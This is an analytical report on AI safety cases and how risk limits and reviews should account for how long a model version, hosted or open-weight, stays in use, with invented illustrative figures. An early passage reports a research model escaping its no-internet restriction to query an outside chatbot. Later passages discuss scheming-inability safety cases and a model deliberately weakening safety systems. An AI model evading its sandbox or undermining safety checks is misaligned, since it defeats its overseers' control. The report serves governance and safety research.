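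Companies can sometimes react much faster than this. OpenAI finished withdrawing the sycophantic update to GPT-4o about four days after it had reached all users. On 20 September 2026, a research model that was supposed to have no internet access used a badly configured network service to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and the company stopped the work after two and a half hours. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a news report from 日本時事新聞, gives these times and adds that OpenAI can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

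Stopping a research model inconveniences only the company's own staff, but withdrawing a public one becomes harder the longer customers have relied on it. A long deployment can therefore weaken this kind of safety case indirectly. If a company could not realistically switch a model off in under six months, its forecast would have to cover six months, and in the simulated example the risk would have crossed the limit halfway through that period.

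The argument has other weak points. If a jailbreak let someone cause a disaster within days, a month would be far too long, and Clymer and colleagues leave such fast attacks as an open problem. They also assume that a new jailbreak does not change how many people attempt an attack. This seems optimistic, since a widely shared method might encourage more people to try. They call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, but still consider it better than no model.

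### What changes when the weights are public

The 2025 safety case covers only models that people reach through a company's servers. One of its supporting claims is that safeguards will stay in place throughout the deployment, because nobody outside the company is likely to be both willing and able to remove them. That claim is false for open-weight models, as OpenAI's retraining of gpt-oss showed.

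Account bans, filters and daily fixes disappear too. In the invented example, getting around the safeguards would take almost no extra time, so the added harm would be 90 expected deaths a year instead of five. Over ten years, that is 900 instead of 50, even if the model doesn't become more dangerous.

The developer also loses the month in which to react. If continued testing showed that the risk had crossed the limit, the developer could only issue a warning. To make an equivalent safety case for open weights, the developer would need to predict before release how dangerous the model will be without safeguards for as long as people use it.

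A developer can argue that a model is too weak to cause the harm in question, even without safeguards. This claim can later become false through post-training enhancements, such as better software for running the model as an agent. In 2024, Clymer and colleagues suggested two ways to deal with this. The developer can track progress in such software and withdraw the model if it becomes dangerous, though Clymer and colleagues note that this works only if the weights are secure. Otherwise, the developer has to show a margin of safety, meaning that the model is so far from the dangerous ability that later improvements are unlikely to close the gap.

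A developer could also argue that society will be better able to cope. In the formula, better defences lower either the damage from a successful attack or the chance that an attack succeeds. Clymer and colleagues mention using AI to find and repair flaws in critical infrastructure. They leave this argument out of their safety case, but it is one of the few that could still work after publication. However, the developer usually has no control over those defences and would be relying on hospitals and power companies to improve them on time.

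### When a safety case stops being valid

Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which six outside reviewers examined for about a day a week over three months. Google DeepMind claims in it that the model cannot cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. It argued that to cause such harm, a model would need to be as good as the best humans at avoiding detection and also understand its own situation. In tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro did not do well enough to meet both conditions.

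*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that reviewers ask how long a safety case is meant to stay valid and what justifies that period. The reviewers who wrote it worry mainly that Google DeepMind is deliberately developing some of the abilities whose absence makes the model safe. For example, a model is more useful when it better understands its own situation. They therefore want the safety case to state which observations would invalidate it.

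If a Google DeepMind model stays below an "alert threshold" in tests, the company assumes that models it develops before the next regular round of tests will also stay below the corresponding danger level. The time between rounds limits how long the company relies on an old test for its new models. It is not an estimate of how long an unchanged model will remain safe. The reviewers also worry mostly about new models, because a version with fixed weights does not gain the abilities that its developer adds to the next one. People can still make the old version more capable by building better software around it, so it also needs a list of warning signs.

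Such a list is hard to write unless the safety case describes the setting precisely. Google DeepMind's safety case covers "internal deployment", but the reviewers could not tell whether this meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They also could not tell whether the "model" included tools and long-term memory. If one team began using Gemini 2.5 Pro and the rest of the company followed a year later, the model's weights would be the same, but the original argument might no longer apply. A safety case therefore needs limits on use as well as a time limit.

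The reviewers also describe a harm that could occur after a model version is retired. A model that helps to write or check a company's safety systems could weaken them, either on purpose or because staff trust it too much, and a later model could then exploit the weakness. A safety case that covered only the first model's time in service would miss this harm.

The reviewers also cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which in 2012 installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million. The reviewers use this example to show that a system can cause severe harm without being unusually good at hiding. It also shows that, for a model with direct access to important systems, even a same-day response could come too late.

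Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering and law at the University of York, have a broader objection to the deployment window. In other industries, engineers begin a safety case when they start designing a system and update it until they retire the system. Feakins and colleagues think AI researchers have kept the term "safety case" but concentrated too much on the decision to release a finished model. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of choices its engineers made throughout its development, not merely because it passed its tests.

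This criticism is fair about training, which the 2024 proposal barely addresses. It is less convincing about the period after release, because Clymer and colleagues asked for continuous monitoring in 2024, and the 2025 example consists largely of post-release procedures. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that AI safety cases include some monitoring, but find the attention to later stages too limited.

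For open weights, following this advice means doing more of the work early, because no one can take the model out of service later. Removing dangerous material from the training data, for instance, can make a model harder to misuse without anyone having to maintain a filter. A developer who waits until release day to think about the model's whole life can no longer make that choice.

### The units in company frameworks

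Leading companies' published frameworks follow only part of Koessler and colleagues' advice. They specify which abilities call for extra safety measures much more clearly than how much risk is acceptable, and they give little detail on the period over which risk is counted.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, describes danger by what a model could help people do. One threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic recommends that the developer of such a model make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. It does not express this standard as a yearly or lifetime probability.

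Under the policy, Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all the models it offers to the public at that time. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. A version that stays in service for 427 days, the median in the earlier sample, would therefore appear in two to five Risk Reports. The company can analyse similar models together, so an old version may get only a few lines in each report.

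The first version of the policy required new tests every three months. According to its list of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026), the company once finished its tests three days late so that its staff could do them better. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. Testing more often is not always safer, because good tests of dangerous abilities take time.

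Each Risk Report has to assess the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. This makes the reports the closest thing in any of the companies' frameworks to a review of every model in service. But they cover only models available to the public on a given date, so they leave out fully retired models, even though Anthropic keeps the weights.

OpenAI's rules have even less to do with time. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model with a "High" level of dangerous ability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. For a "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development. "Sufficiently" could refer to a year, to the model's whole life or to neither. OpenAI was rewriting this framework in August 2026, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

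OpenAI also has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets European and Californian rules and applies to models it has released and some it uses internally. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the framework counts a risk as systemic if a model could foreseeably cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage in a single incident. This threshold measures the severity of an incident but not its probability in a given year. Blockport also reports that OpenAI considers at least every six months whether its reports on models need updating.

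OpenAI began to use the language of safety cases in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026. The company wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could soon be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities appear as models improve.

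On 18 November it followed this with OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to outsiders. 日本時事新聞 reports that a model has to pass a safety review before each move to the next stage, and that OpenAI may stop training or hold back a release if the evidence is not good enough. During research, the company relies mainly on isolating the model. After release, it relies more on the model's own behaviour, on filters and on investigating suspicious users.

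These reviews depend on who can use the model, which is sensible because a wider audience means more exposure. But a released model has no next stage, so unless something goes wrong, a version in its third year of public use would not get another of these reviews. OpenAI would rely on monitoring to notice that the original evidence was out of date.

Google DeepMind uses critical capability levels, the levels of ability at which a model could become dangerous. It tests for them in three areas: misuse, AI research and misalignment. Like the other two companies' thresholds, these levels describe what a model can do, not how much risk it may create per year.

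### Lifecycle duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, imposes extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk, which in practice means the most capable models. They have to evaluate the models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the models against attackers and keep technical documentation up to date. The European Commission can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but a recall cannot remove copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

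Companies that put a general-purpose model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have extra time under the Act, until 2 August 2027, to bring it into line with the rules. Ten of the fifteen Anthropic and OpenAI versions in the earlier sample came out before 2 August 2025, and all ten had reached their retirement dates by the end of October 2026. Most hosted models that qualify for the extra time will therefore have been retired before the deadline, while open-weight models from the same period will still be in circulation.

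The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show they comply. Its signatories write a report on each model with systemic risk, explaining why they consider the risk acceptable. They must update it if they have good reason to think this explanation no longer holds, for example because of a serious incident, a change in how people use the model, or better test methods. If the risk becomes unacceptable, they must act, which can include withdrawing the model.

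For their most capable models, signatories also have to send an updated report at least every six months. They can skip it if the model's abilities, tendencies and available tools have not changed since the last report. This exception reasonably avoids paperwork, but it works against watching old models more closely. A version usually drops out of the "most capable" group when its successor arrives, and an unchanged version can be exempt even before then. After that, a new check happens only if someone notices that circumstances have changed.

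One duty in the Code does last longer than a model's service. Signatories must protect a model's weights from theft until they publish or securely delete them. A company that keeps its retired models, as Anthropic has promised to do, would therefore have to keep guarding their weights. The duty also ends once someone else has published the weights of a more capable model, on the reasoning that a thief would then gain little.

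These duties and dates come from the original texts. The Commission proposed changes to the Act in November 2025, so a company would need to check which amendments have since taken effect.

### Repeated checks and wider margins

The table brings these approaches together.

| Approach | How it expresses the limit | What leads to a new check |
|---|---|---|
| Clymer and colleagues, 2024 | Chance of catastrophe per deployment window | The end of the window, or new evidence |
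| Clymer and colleagues, 2025 | Expected harm per year | Testing throughout deployment |
| Anthropic | Dangerous abilities, plus a written assessment of the remaining risk | Every three to six months, or a much more capable model |
| OpenAI | Dangerous abilities, plus "sufficiently minimized" risk | A move to the next stage of use |
| Google DeepMind | Dangerous abilities | Regular testing intervals |
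| EU Code of Practice | Risk that the company can justify as acceptable | A relevant change, and every six months for some models |

None of them sets a lower yearly limit for a version that has been, or will be, in service for a long time. The 2024 deployment window comes closest, but only if the developer asks for a long window at the start. Otherwise, a version that stays in service longer goes through more checks against the same standard.

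Repeating a check can still reduce risk a great deal. Suppose a hosted model is safe at release, but each year there is a 5% chance that someone finds a technique that makes it dangerous. From then on it would cause a catastrophe at a rate of 10% a year. Suppose also that every check detects the change and that the provider then withdraws the model. (These numbers are invented too.)

| Checks after release | Risk over one year | Risk over ten years |
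|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24% | 15% |
| Every six months, with immediate withdrawal | 0.12% | 1.0% |
| Constant monitoring, with one month to withdraw | 0.04% | 0.3% |

Over ten years, a check every six months lowers the risk by a factor of about 15. A tougher test on release day might have achieved nothing, because the model was safe then. The benefit depends on the quality of the checks. If each one has only a 50% chance of detecting the change, the ten-year risk is about 2.6%. Even with perfect checks, the risk over ten years is about eight times the risk over one, so limiting the total risk would require another rule.

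An open-weight model stays in the table's top row however often its developer tests it. The developer can compensate only through the margin of safety, whose size should depend on time. Suppose a score of 60 on a test of hacking ability would be dangerous, and better software raises any model's score by four points a year. A provider that tests a hosted model every six months and needs a month to withdraw it has to allow for seven months of progress, or just over two points, so it could release a model that scores 57. A developer that wants an open-weight model to stay below 60 for ten years has to allow for 40 points, so it could release nothing that scores above 20.

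In this example, the standard becomes stricter the longer the model could remain dangerous before anyone could stop it. For the hosted model, that period is seven months, whether the model stays in service for one year or ten. If customers depended on the model so much that withdrawing it would take at least six months, the provider would have to allow for a full year of progress, and the highest acceptable score would fall to 56. For open weights, the period lasts as long as people keep using the model.

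A margin of 40 points would restrict developers to releasing much weaker models. Clymer and colleagues give GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, as an example of a model unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but few people would choose such a model for serious work today. The calculation also assumes steady progress, and a single invention could use up several years of the margin at once. A developer could reasonably choose a shorter horizon by arguing that better defences will make the old danger less important after, say, three years, but it would need evidence for that argument before publishing the weights.

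## Five lifetime rules tested on the same three models

A wider margin of safety is one of several ways to make a standard depend on time. We can compare them using three hypothetical models, each with a starting hazard rate of 0.1% a year. One company hosts the first for a year, and another hosts the second for 3.4 years. A third company publishes its model's weights, which stay in significant use for ten years. If the hazard rates stay constant, the lifetime risks are 0.10%, 0.34% and 1.0%. Using the same starting rate for all three favors the open model, because users can remove its safeguards, but it isolates the effect of time.

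A regulator could apply any of these rules, whose limits are also invented:

1. Flat limit: no version may exceed 0.1% a year.
2. Divided limit: each version may carry 0.1% over its whole life, so its yearly limit is 0.1% divided by the lifetime its developer declares.
3. Renewable permit: a version may have a rate of up to 0.1% a year, but its permission lasts one year and the developer must pass a new assessment to renew it.
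4. No-recall standard: the limit is 0.1% a year for hosted versions and 0.01% for any release that nobody can withdraw.
5. Shared limit: all the versions that a developer has in service may together carry 0.1% a year.

The table also shows what happens if a developer releases ten hosted versions in a row, each for one year at 0.1%.

| Rule | Hosted for 1 year | Hosted for 3.4 years | Open weights, 10 years | Ten one-year versions | Easiest way round the rule |
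|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat limit | Passes | Passes | Passes | All pass, 1.0% in total | Run many versions at once |
| Divided limit | Passes | Must fall to 0.029% a year | Must fall to 0.01% a year | All pass, 1.0% in total | Declare a short life, then renew or relabel |
| Renewable permit | Passes | Passes if renewed three times | Passes once, and later refusals have no effect | All pass, 1.0% in total | Make the version too important to refuse |
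| No-recall standard | Passes | Passes | Must fall to 0.01% a year | All pass, 1.0% in total | Describe a limited download as reversible |
| Shared limit | Passes alone | Passes alone | Passes alone, but uses the whole limit for ten years | Pass if they never overlap | Move a version to another company |

### The flat limit

Most published proposals that put a number on AI risk use a yearly figure. Koessler and colleagues suggest counting harm over 12 months because that fits the business cycle. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) gives the example of allowing at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, measure AI misuse in expected harm per year.

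A flat limit doesn't require a forecast of how long a version will last, so a developer gains nothing by declaring a short life or renaming old weights. It also treats ten one-year versions the same as one ten-year version, and lets each year's benefits justify that year's risk.

But every version has its own allowance, so a company with ten versions in service may create a risk of about 1% a year. The 12-month period can also leave out slow harms. Koessler and colleagues point out that developing a biological weapon may take several years. The one-year model could help someone start such a project and be retired long before the attack. A regulator could avoid this by counting each harm in the year when the model contributed to it.

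The best objection to the flat limit is that it treats models the same whether or not they can be withdrawn after a mistake. If the regulator discovers after two years that the real rate is 1% a year, the provider of the 3.4-year model can withdraw it, but nobody can withdraw the open model.

### The divided limit

No published proposal seems to divide a fixed lifetime limit by a version's declared lifetime, so this rule was constructed for this report. It is most similar to Clymer and colleagues' deployment window.

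This rule is the only one of the five that directly caps the risk over each version's whole life. Each of the three models could have at most a 0.1% chance of causing the harm, however long people used it. The rule would also give a developer planning a long deployment a reason to build in more safety during training.

This rule has the same loophole as the deployment window. A company that wants to host a version for ten years can declare one year at a time and end up with an allowance of 1.0%, ten times what the rule was meant to permit. It could get the same result by retraining the model slightly each year and releasing it under a new name.

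A running total would catch the repeated declarations. After one year at 0.1%, a version would have used up its lifetime allowance and would have to be withdrawn, while a version at 0.05% could stay deployed for a second year.

To catch relabelling, the regulator would also have to decide when a version counts as new. Tse and colleagues advise developers to repeat the relevant tests after any material change in training data, later training, architecture, tools or release method. A regulator could use the same list and keep the old running total if nothing on it had changed. A developer that released ten genuinely different versions would still get an allowance for each.

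Suppose a hospital needs two more months to check a replacement. Keeping the old version for that time would add only about 0.017% to the risk. But under the running total, a version with no allowance left would have to stop on schedule, which might be more dangerous for the patients.

Even without a running total, the divided limit encourages developers to replace versions quickly. In the earlier example of yearly replacement, switching versions alone added nearly twice the lifetime allowance this rule is meant to protect.

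For open weights, a declared lifetime is only a prediction, and even an honest prediction can be badly wrong, as the case of Stable Diffusion 1.5 shows. The regulator would probably have to assume a standard period, such as ten years, unless the developer had good evidence for a shorter one.

### Permits that expire

The EU's AI Act already sets expiry dates on approvals for some AI. Certificates for high-risk AI systems last at most four or five years, depending on the type of system (European Commission, *Article 44*). The outside body that issues a certificate can extend it after a reassessment, and must suspend, withdraw or restrict it if the system no longer meets the requirements and the provider does not fix the problem in time. These certificates cover systems for particular high-risk purposes, not general model versions.

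Licensing the most capable models also has support. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) discusses requiring developers to get a licence before they widely deploy a frontier model, and perhaps before they develop one, since someone could steal or leak the model before deployment. *Certified Safe* (2024) lists Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, among those who had told the US Senate they favoured licensing.

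Some proposals for controlling AI chips also include explicit expiry. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a chip might need a digital licence for certain tasks, such as very large training runs, and an authority could end permission by refusing to renew the licence. The licences in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) expire after the chip has done a set amount of computing.

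That second design would suit model versions with very different audiences. If a permit expired after a fixed number of requests, a popular chatbot would come up for review much sooner than a specialised model with a few thousand users. The regulator could also limit every permit to one year, because a single capable attacker could cause some harms even with a model that few people use.

The attraction of an expiring permit is that nobody has to predict a version's whole life. Suppose that 18 months after the release of the 3.4-year model, someone finds a technique that raises its hazard rate to 1% a year. If nobody intervenes, the total risk by retirement is about 2.0%. If the regulator notices at the next renewal, six months later, and refuses a new permit, the total is about 0.65%. (The technique and its effect are invented.)

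Declaring one year and renewing is how the permit is supposed to work, so it is no longer evasion. Relabelling helps only if first permits are easier to get than renewals, and the regulator can prevent that difference by using the same tests for both.

The main weakness of this rule is that the regulator may never refuse a renewal. By the third renewal, many customers may depend on the version. A three-month wind-down would protect them, but at a risk of 1% a year it would add 0.25 percentage points, more than the normal limit allows in two years. The regulator might therefore renew a permit that it would have refused to a new model. The agreed triggers and backup systems that O'Brien and colleagues recommend for emergencies would make such a renewal less likely.

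None of this works for the open model. Only the first permit has any practical effect, and chip licences would not reach copies running on ordinary computers people already own. A regulator could issue an initial permit covering all ten years, but would then have to choose a limit for the whole period, which brings back the problems of the divided limit.

### The no-recall standard

Several proposals support a special standard for open weights, though mostly for reasons other than years of use. Tse and colleagues want lower danger thresholds. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes several tiers of openness and would allow an open release only with credible evidence that its developer can deal with the risks. Koessler and colleagues recommend a larger margin of safety for harms that are more serious and harder to reverse.

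Anterola and colleagues get a similar result by changing the risk estimate instead of the limit. They multiply the expected yearly harm by an exposure factor, which is 1 for a model publicly available through an API, less than 1 for a model with restricted access, and possibly more than 1 for open weights. A factor of ten would have the same effect as a limit ten times stricter. But their factor reflects how people can copy, retrain and automate an open model, so it would apply even if everyone stopped using the model after a year. The tenfold difference in the no-recall standard is an invented figure, chosen to match the ten years of use.

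This rule depends on whether outsiders have the weights, which an inspector can check. The developer cannot loosen it by promising a short deployment or by renaming the model. It is also strictest in the cases where a mistake would last longest.

Some cases are borderline. Tse and colleagues suggest letting only approved users download certain models. A developer could argue that such a release is reversible because it knows who has the file, but one leak would make it permanent. Another developer might host a model for a year under the looser limit, then publish the weights when it retires the model. The regulator would then have to apply the stricter limit, much as Tse and colleagues recommend new tests when the method of release changes.

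The burden falls on open developers and the people who use their models. Özcan and colleagues cite nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects on the software site GitHub in 2024, almost twice as many as a year earlier, with growing numbers of contributors in Asia, Africa and Latin America. Security teams can inspect open models and run them on their own computers without depending on a few large companies. A strict standard that kept such a model from them could raise some risks while lowering others.

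Most open models would not need such a strict standard. Tse and colleagues recommend simpler checks for those well below the frontier. They also think the acceptable level of ability depends on how well society can withstand misuse, so a regulator could relax the standard as defences improve.

Competition is harder to deal with. Özcan and colleagues warn that one company can publish a model that another considers too dangerous to release openly. If only one country adopted the no-recall standard, the standard would burden its developers, while attackers could download a similar model from elsewhere. Governments have recognised restrictions on open release as one of the strongest safeguards, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, but they have no clear procedure for deciding when to use them.

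### One limit for all of a developer's versions

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* comes closest to the shared limit. It treats the acceptable level of risk as a budget that developers may allocate, for example by accepting more risk from a model's programming ability and less from something else. *CENTRY* also uses a total risk budget, but divides it among the datasets, hardware and models that make up an AI system. The version tested here adapts these ideas into one yearly limit for everything a developer has in service.

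If one company ran all three invented models at once, their combined rate would be 0.3% a year, three times the limit. The company would have to reduce the average rate to about 0.033% a year per model or offer fewer models. After 3.4 years only the open model would remain, but its rate of 0.1% a year would still equal the whole limit. The company could not release anything else with a measurable risk until people stopped using the open model.

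Keeping an old version deployed therefore uses up allowance that the company could have used for a new one, even though the rule never mentions lifetime. Ten one-year versions in a row get the same total allowance as one version that lasts ten years, and relabelling a version does not create a new allowance. Unlike the flat limit, this rule also stops a company from multiplying its allowance by offering many versions at once.

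Choosing the shared limit would be contentious. Koessler and colleagues describe how US regulators of rocket launches replaced three separate limits of 30 in a million, one for each hazard, with a combined limit of 100 in a million, which hardly changed the total. If a regulator did the same for a company with three AI models, the combined limit would be about 0.3%, not 0.1%. The main difference would come with a fourth model, which would no longer raise the total limit.

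If the regulator applies the limit to the combined rate at every moment, the rule could also force companies to rush replacements. Suppose a company's old version and its successor each have a rate of 0.06% a year. Running both at once would exceed the limit, so customers would have no time to test the new version before losing the old one. If the regulator instead counted the risk accumulated over the year, a 60-day overlap would raise the total from 0.06% to only about 0.07%.

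A company could still evade the rule by transferring an old version to a subsidiary or another company. The regulator could count a version against its original developer wherever it is deployed, though that would seem harsh on the developer if the new owner had removed the safeguards.

The choice of baseline creates a less obvious loophole. Koessler and colleagues ask whether a company should measure a new model's added risk against a baseline that includes the company's existing models. If it did, a successor as dangerous as the old version would seem to add no risk. The shared limit works only if the company counts the full risk of its own models.

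Anthropic's Risk Reports, first published in February 2026, show that a company can at least assess all its public models together. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis from GovAI, notes that the reports also cover models that only Anthropic's staff use, if these pose significant additional risks. But Anthropic's policy sets no numerical limit on the models' combined risk.

It also shows why a company might not want to adopt one alone. An earlier version of the policy committed Anthropic to reducing its models' risk to an acceptable absolute level whatever other developers did. Anthropic dropped this commitment from the current version because, it argues, if careful companies stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace of development. This argument is convenient for a company that wants to keep releasing models, but it has some merit. A shared limit would be much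 more useful if it applied to every large developer.

### When an estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten

All five rules assume that assessors can estimate a model's yearly risk. Suppose they can only say that each model's risk is between 0.03% and 0.3% a year. The divided limit is 0.1% a year for the one-year model and 0.029% for the 3.4-year model, and the difference between those limits is much smaller than the uncertainty. If assessors passed one model and failed the other on this evidence, they would be presenting a guess as a measurement.

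The example is not unusually pessimistic. In Anterola and colleagues' central estimate, a developer would have to limit exposure to a model with strong hacking abilities to about 1.5% of what public API access creates to keep the expected added harm below $1 billion a year. This relies on an estimate that cybercrime causes $500 billion of damage a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Varying only the damage estimate across that range moves the limit from about 7.5% to 0.75%. They stress that their figures are illustrative.

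*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes the cautious option of comparing the limit with the top of the estimated range. All three invented models would then fail even the flat limit, because their rates could be as high as 0.3%. This gives developers a reason to collect better evidence, but they may not be able to if the catastrophe is rare.

Numerical limits also give developers a reason to choose convenient estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors and asking different people about separate steps of an attack, so that no single person's guess decides the result. The divided limit is especially vulnerable because it uses two estimates. A developer who reports half the true rate and half the true lifetime can get approval for a model with four times the permitted risk.

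A more basic problem is that developers seldom say how much risk they accept, and without that a regulator has no lifetime limit to divide. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* found in 2025 that none had set an explicit risk tolerance of the kind it recommends. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives an example of a company that scored its models' risk from 1 to 5 but never said what score would be too high.

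The no-recall standard works best under this uncertainty because a regulator can express it as a harder test instead of a smaller probability. Anterola and colleagues propose extra safeguards for any model that can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network with a fixed amount of computing. They would keep this trigger even if their estimates of harm changed. The test result still depends on the number of attempts. GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten, which is consistent with a true success rate from 3% to 56%.

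The computing budget also matters, because models succeeded more often with more computing, with no sign of levelling off. If the price of computing halves every two years, as in the earlier illustration, an attacker in ten years could buy 32 times as much for the same money. Testers could therefore give an open-weight model that larger budget before release, while a hosted model would need only enough to cover the time until its next review.

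### If the hazard rate falls quickly

Much of the case for treating long-lived models differently depends on the hazard rate staying fairly constant. The next table compares the three models under a constant rate and under a rate that starts at 0.1% and halves every year.

| | Hosted for 1 year | Hosted for 3.4 years | Open weights, 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime risk, constant rate | 0.10% | 0.34% | 1.0% |
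| Lifetime risk, rate halves every year | 0.07% | 0.13% | 0.14% |
| Highest starting rate under a 0.1% lifetime limit, constant rate | 0.1% | 0.029% | 0.01% |
| Highest starting rate under a 0.1% lifetime limit, rate halves every year | 0.14% | 0.077% | 0.069% |

With the falling rate, the flat limit looks much better, because the open model needs to start only twice as safe as the one-year model rather than ten times as safe. A regulator who still divided the limit by ten years would make the open model's standard about seven times too strict.

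The objection to splitting a long deployment into short ones becomes stronger. If each of ten one-year versions starts at 0.1%, their combined risk over the decade is about 0.72%, five times the risk of keeping the first version throughout. A rule that encourages frequent replacement would then increase the total risk unless the newer versions were much safer.

Expiring permits would still help, but the first assessment would matter most because half of the open model's lifetime risk would fall in the first year. The shared limit could adjust by itself if the company updated its estimates. By the start of its fourth year, the open model would use only 0.0125 percentage points of the 0.1% allowance, leaving room for new releases.

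The no-recall standard would lose much of its justification for a tenfold difference, but the argument from mistakes would still hold, because a developer who expects the rate to halve every year may be wrong. If the rate rises first, as in an earlier example, only a provider that hosts the model can avoid most of the risk by withdrawing it. The constant-rate rows remain the better guide for harms that show little sign of fading, such as the making of sexual images of children.
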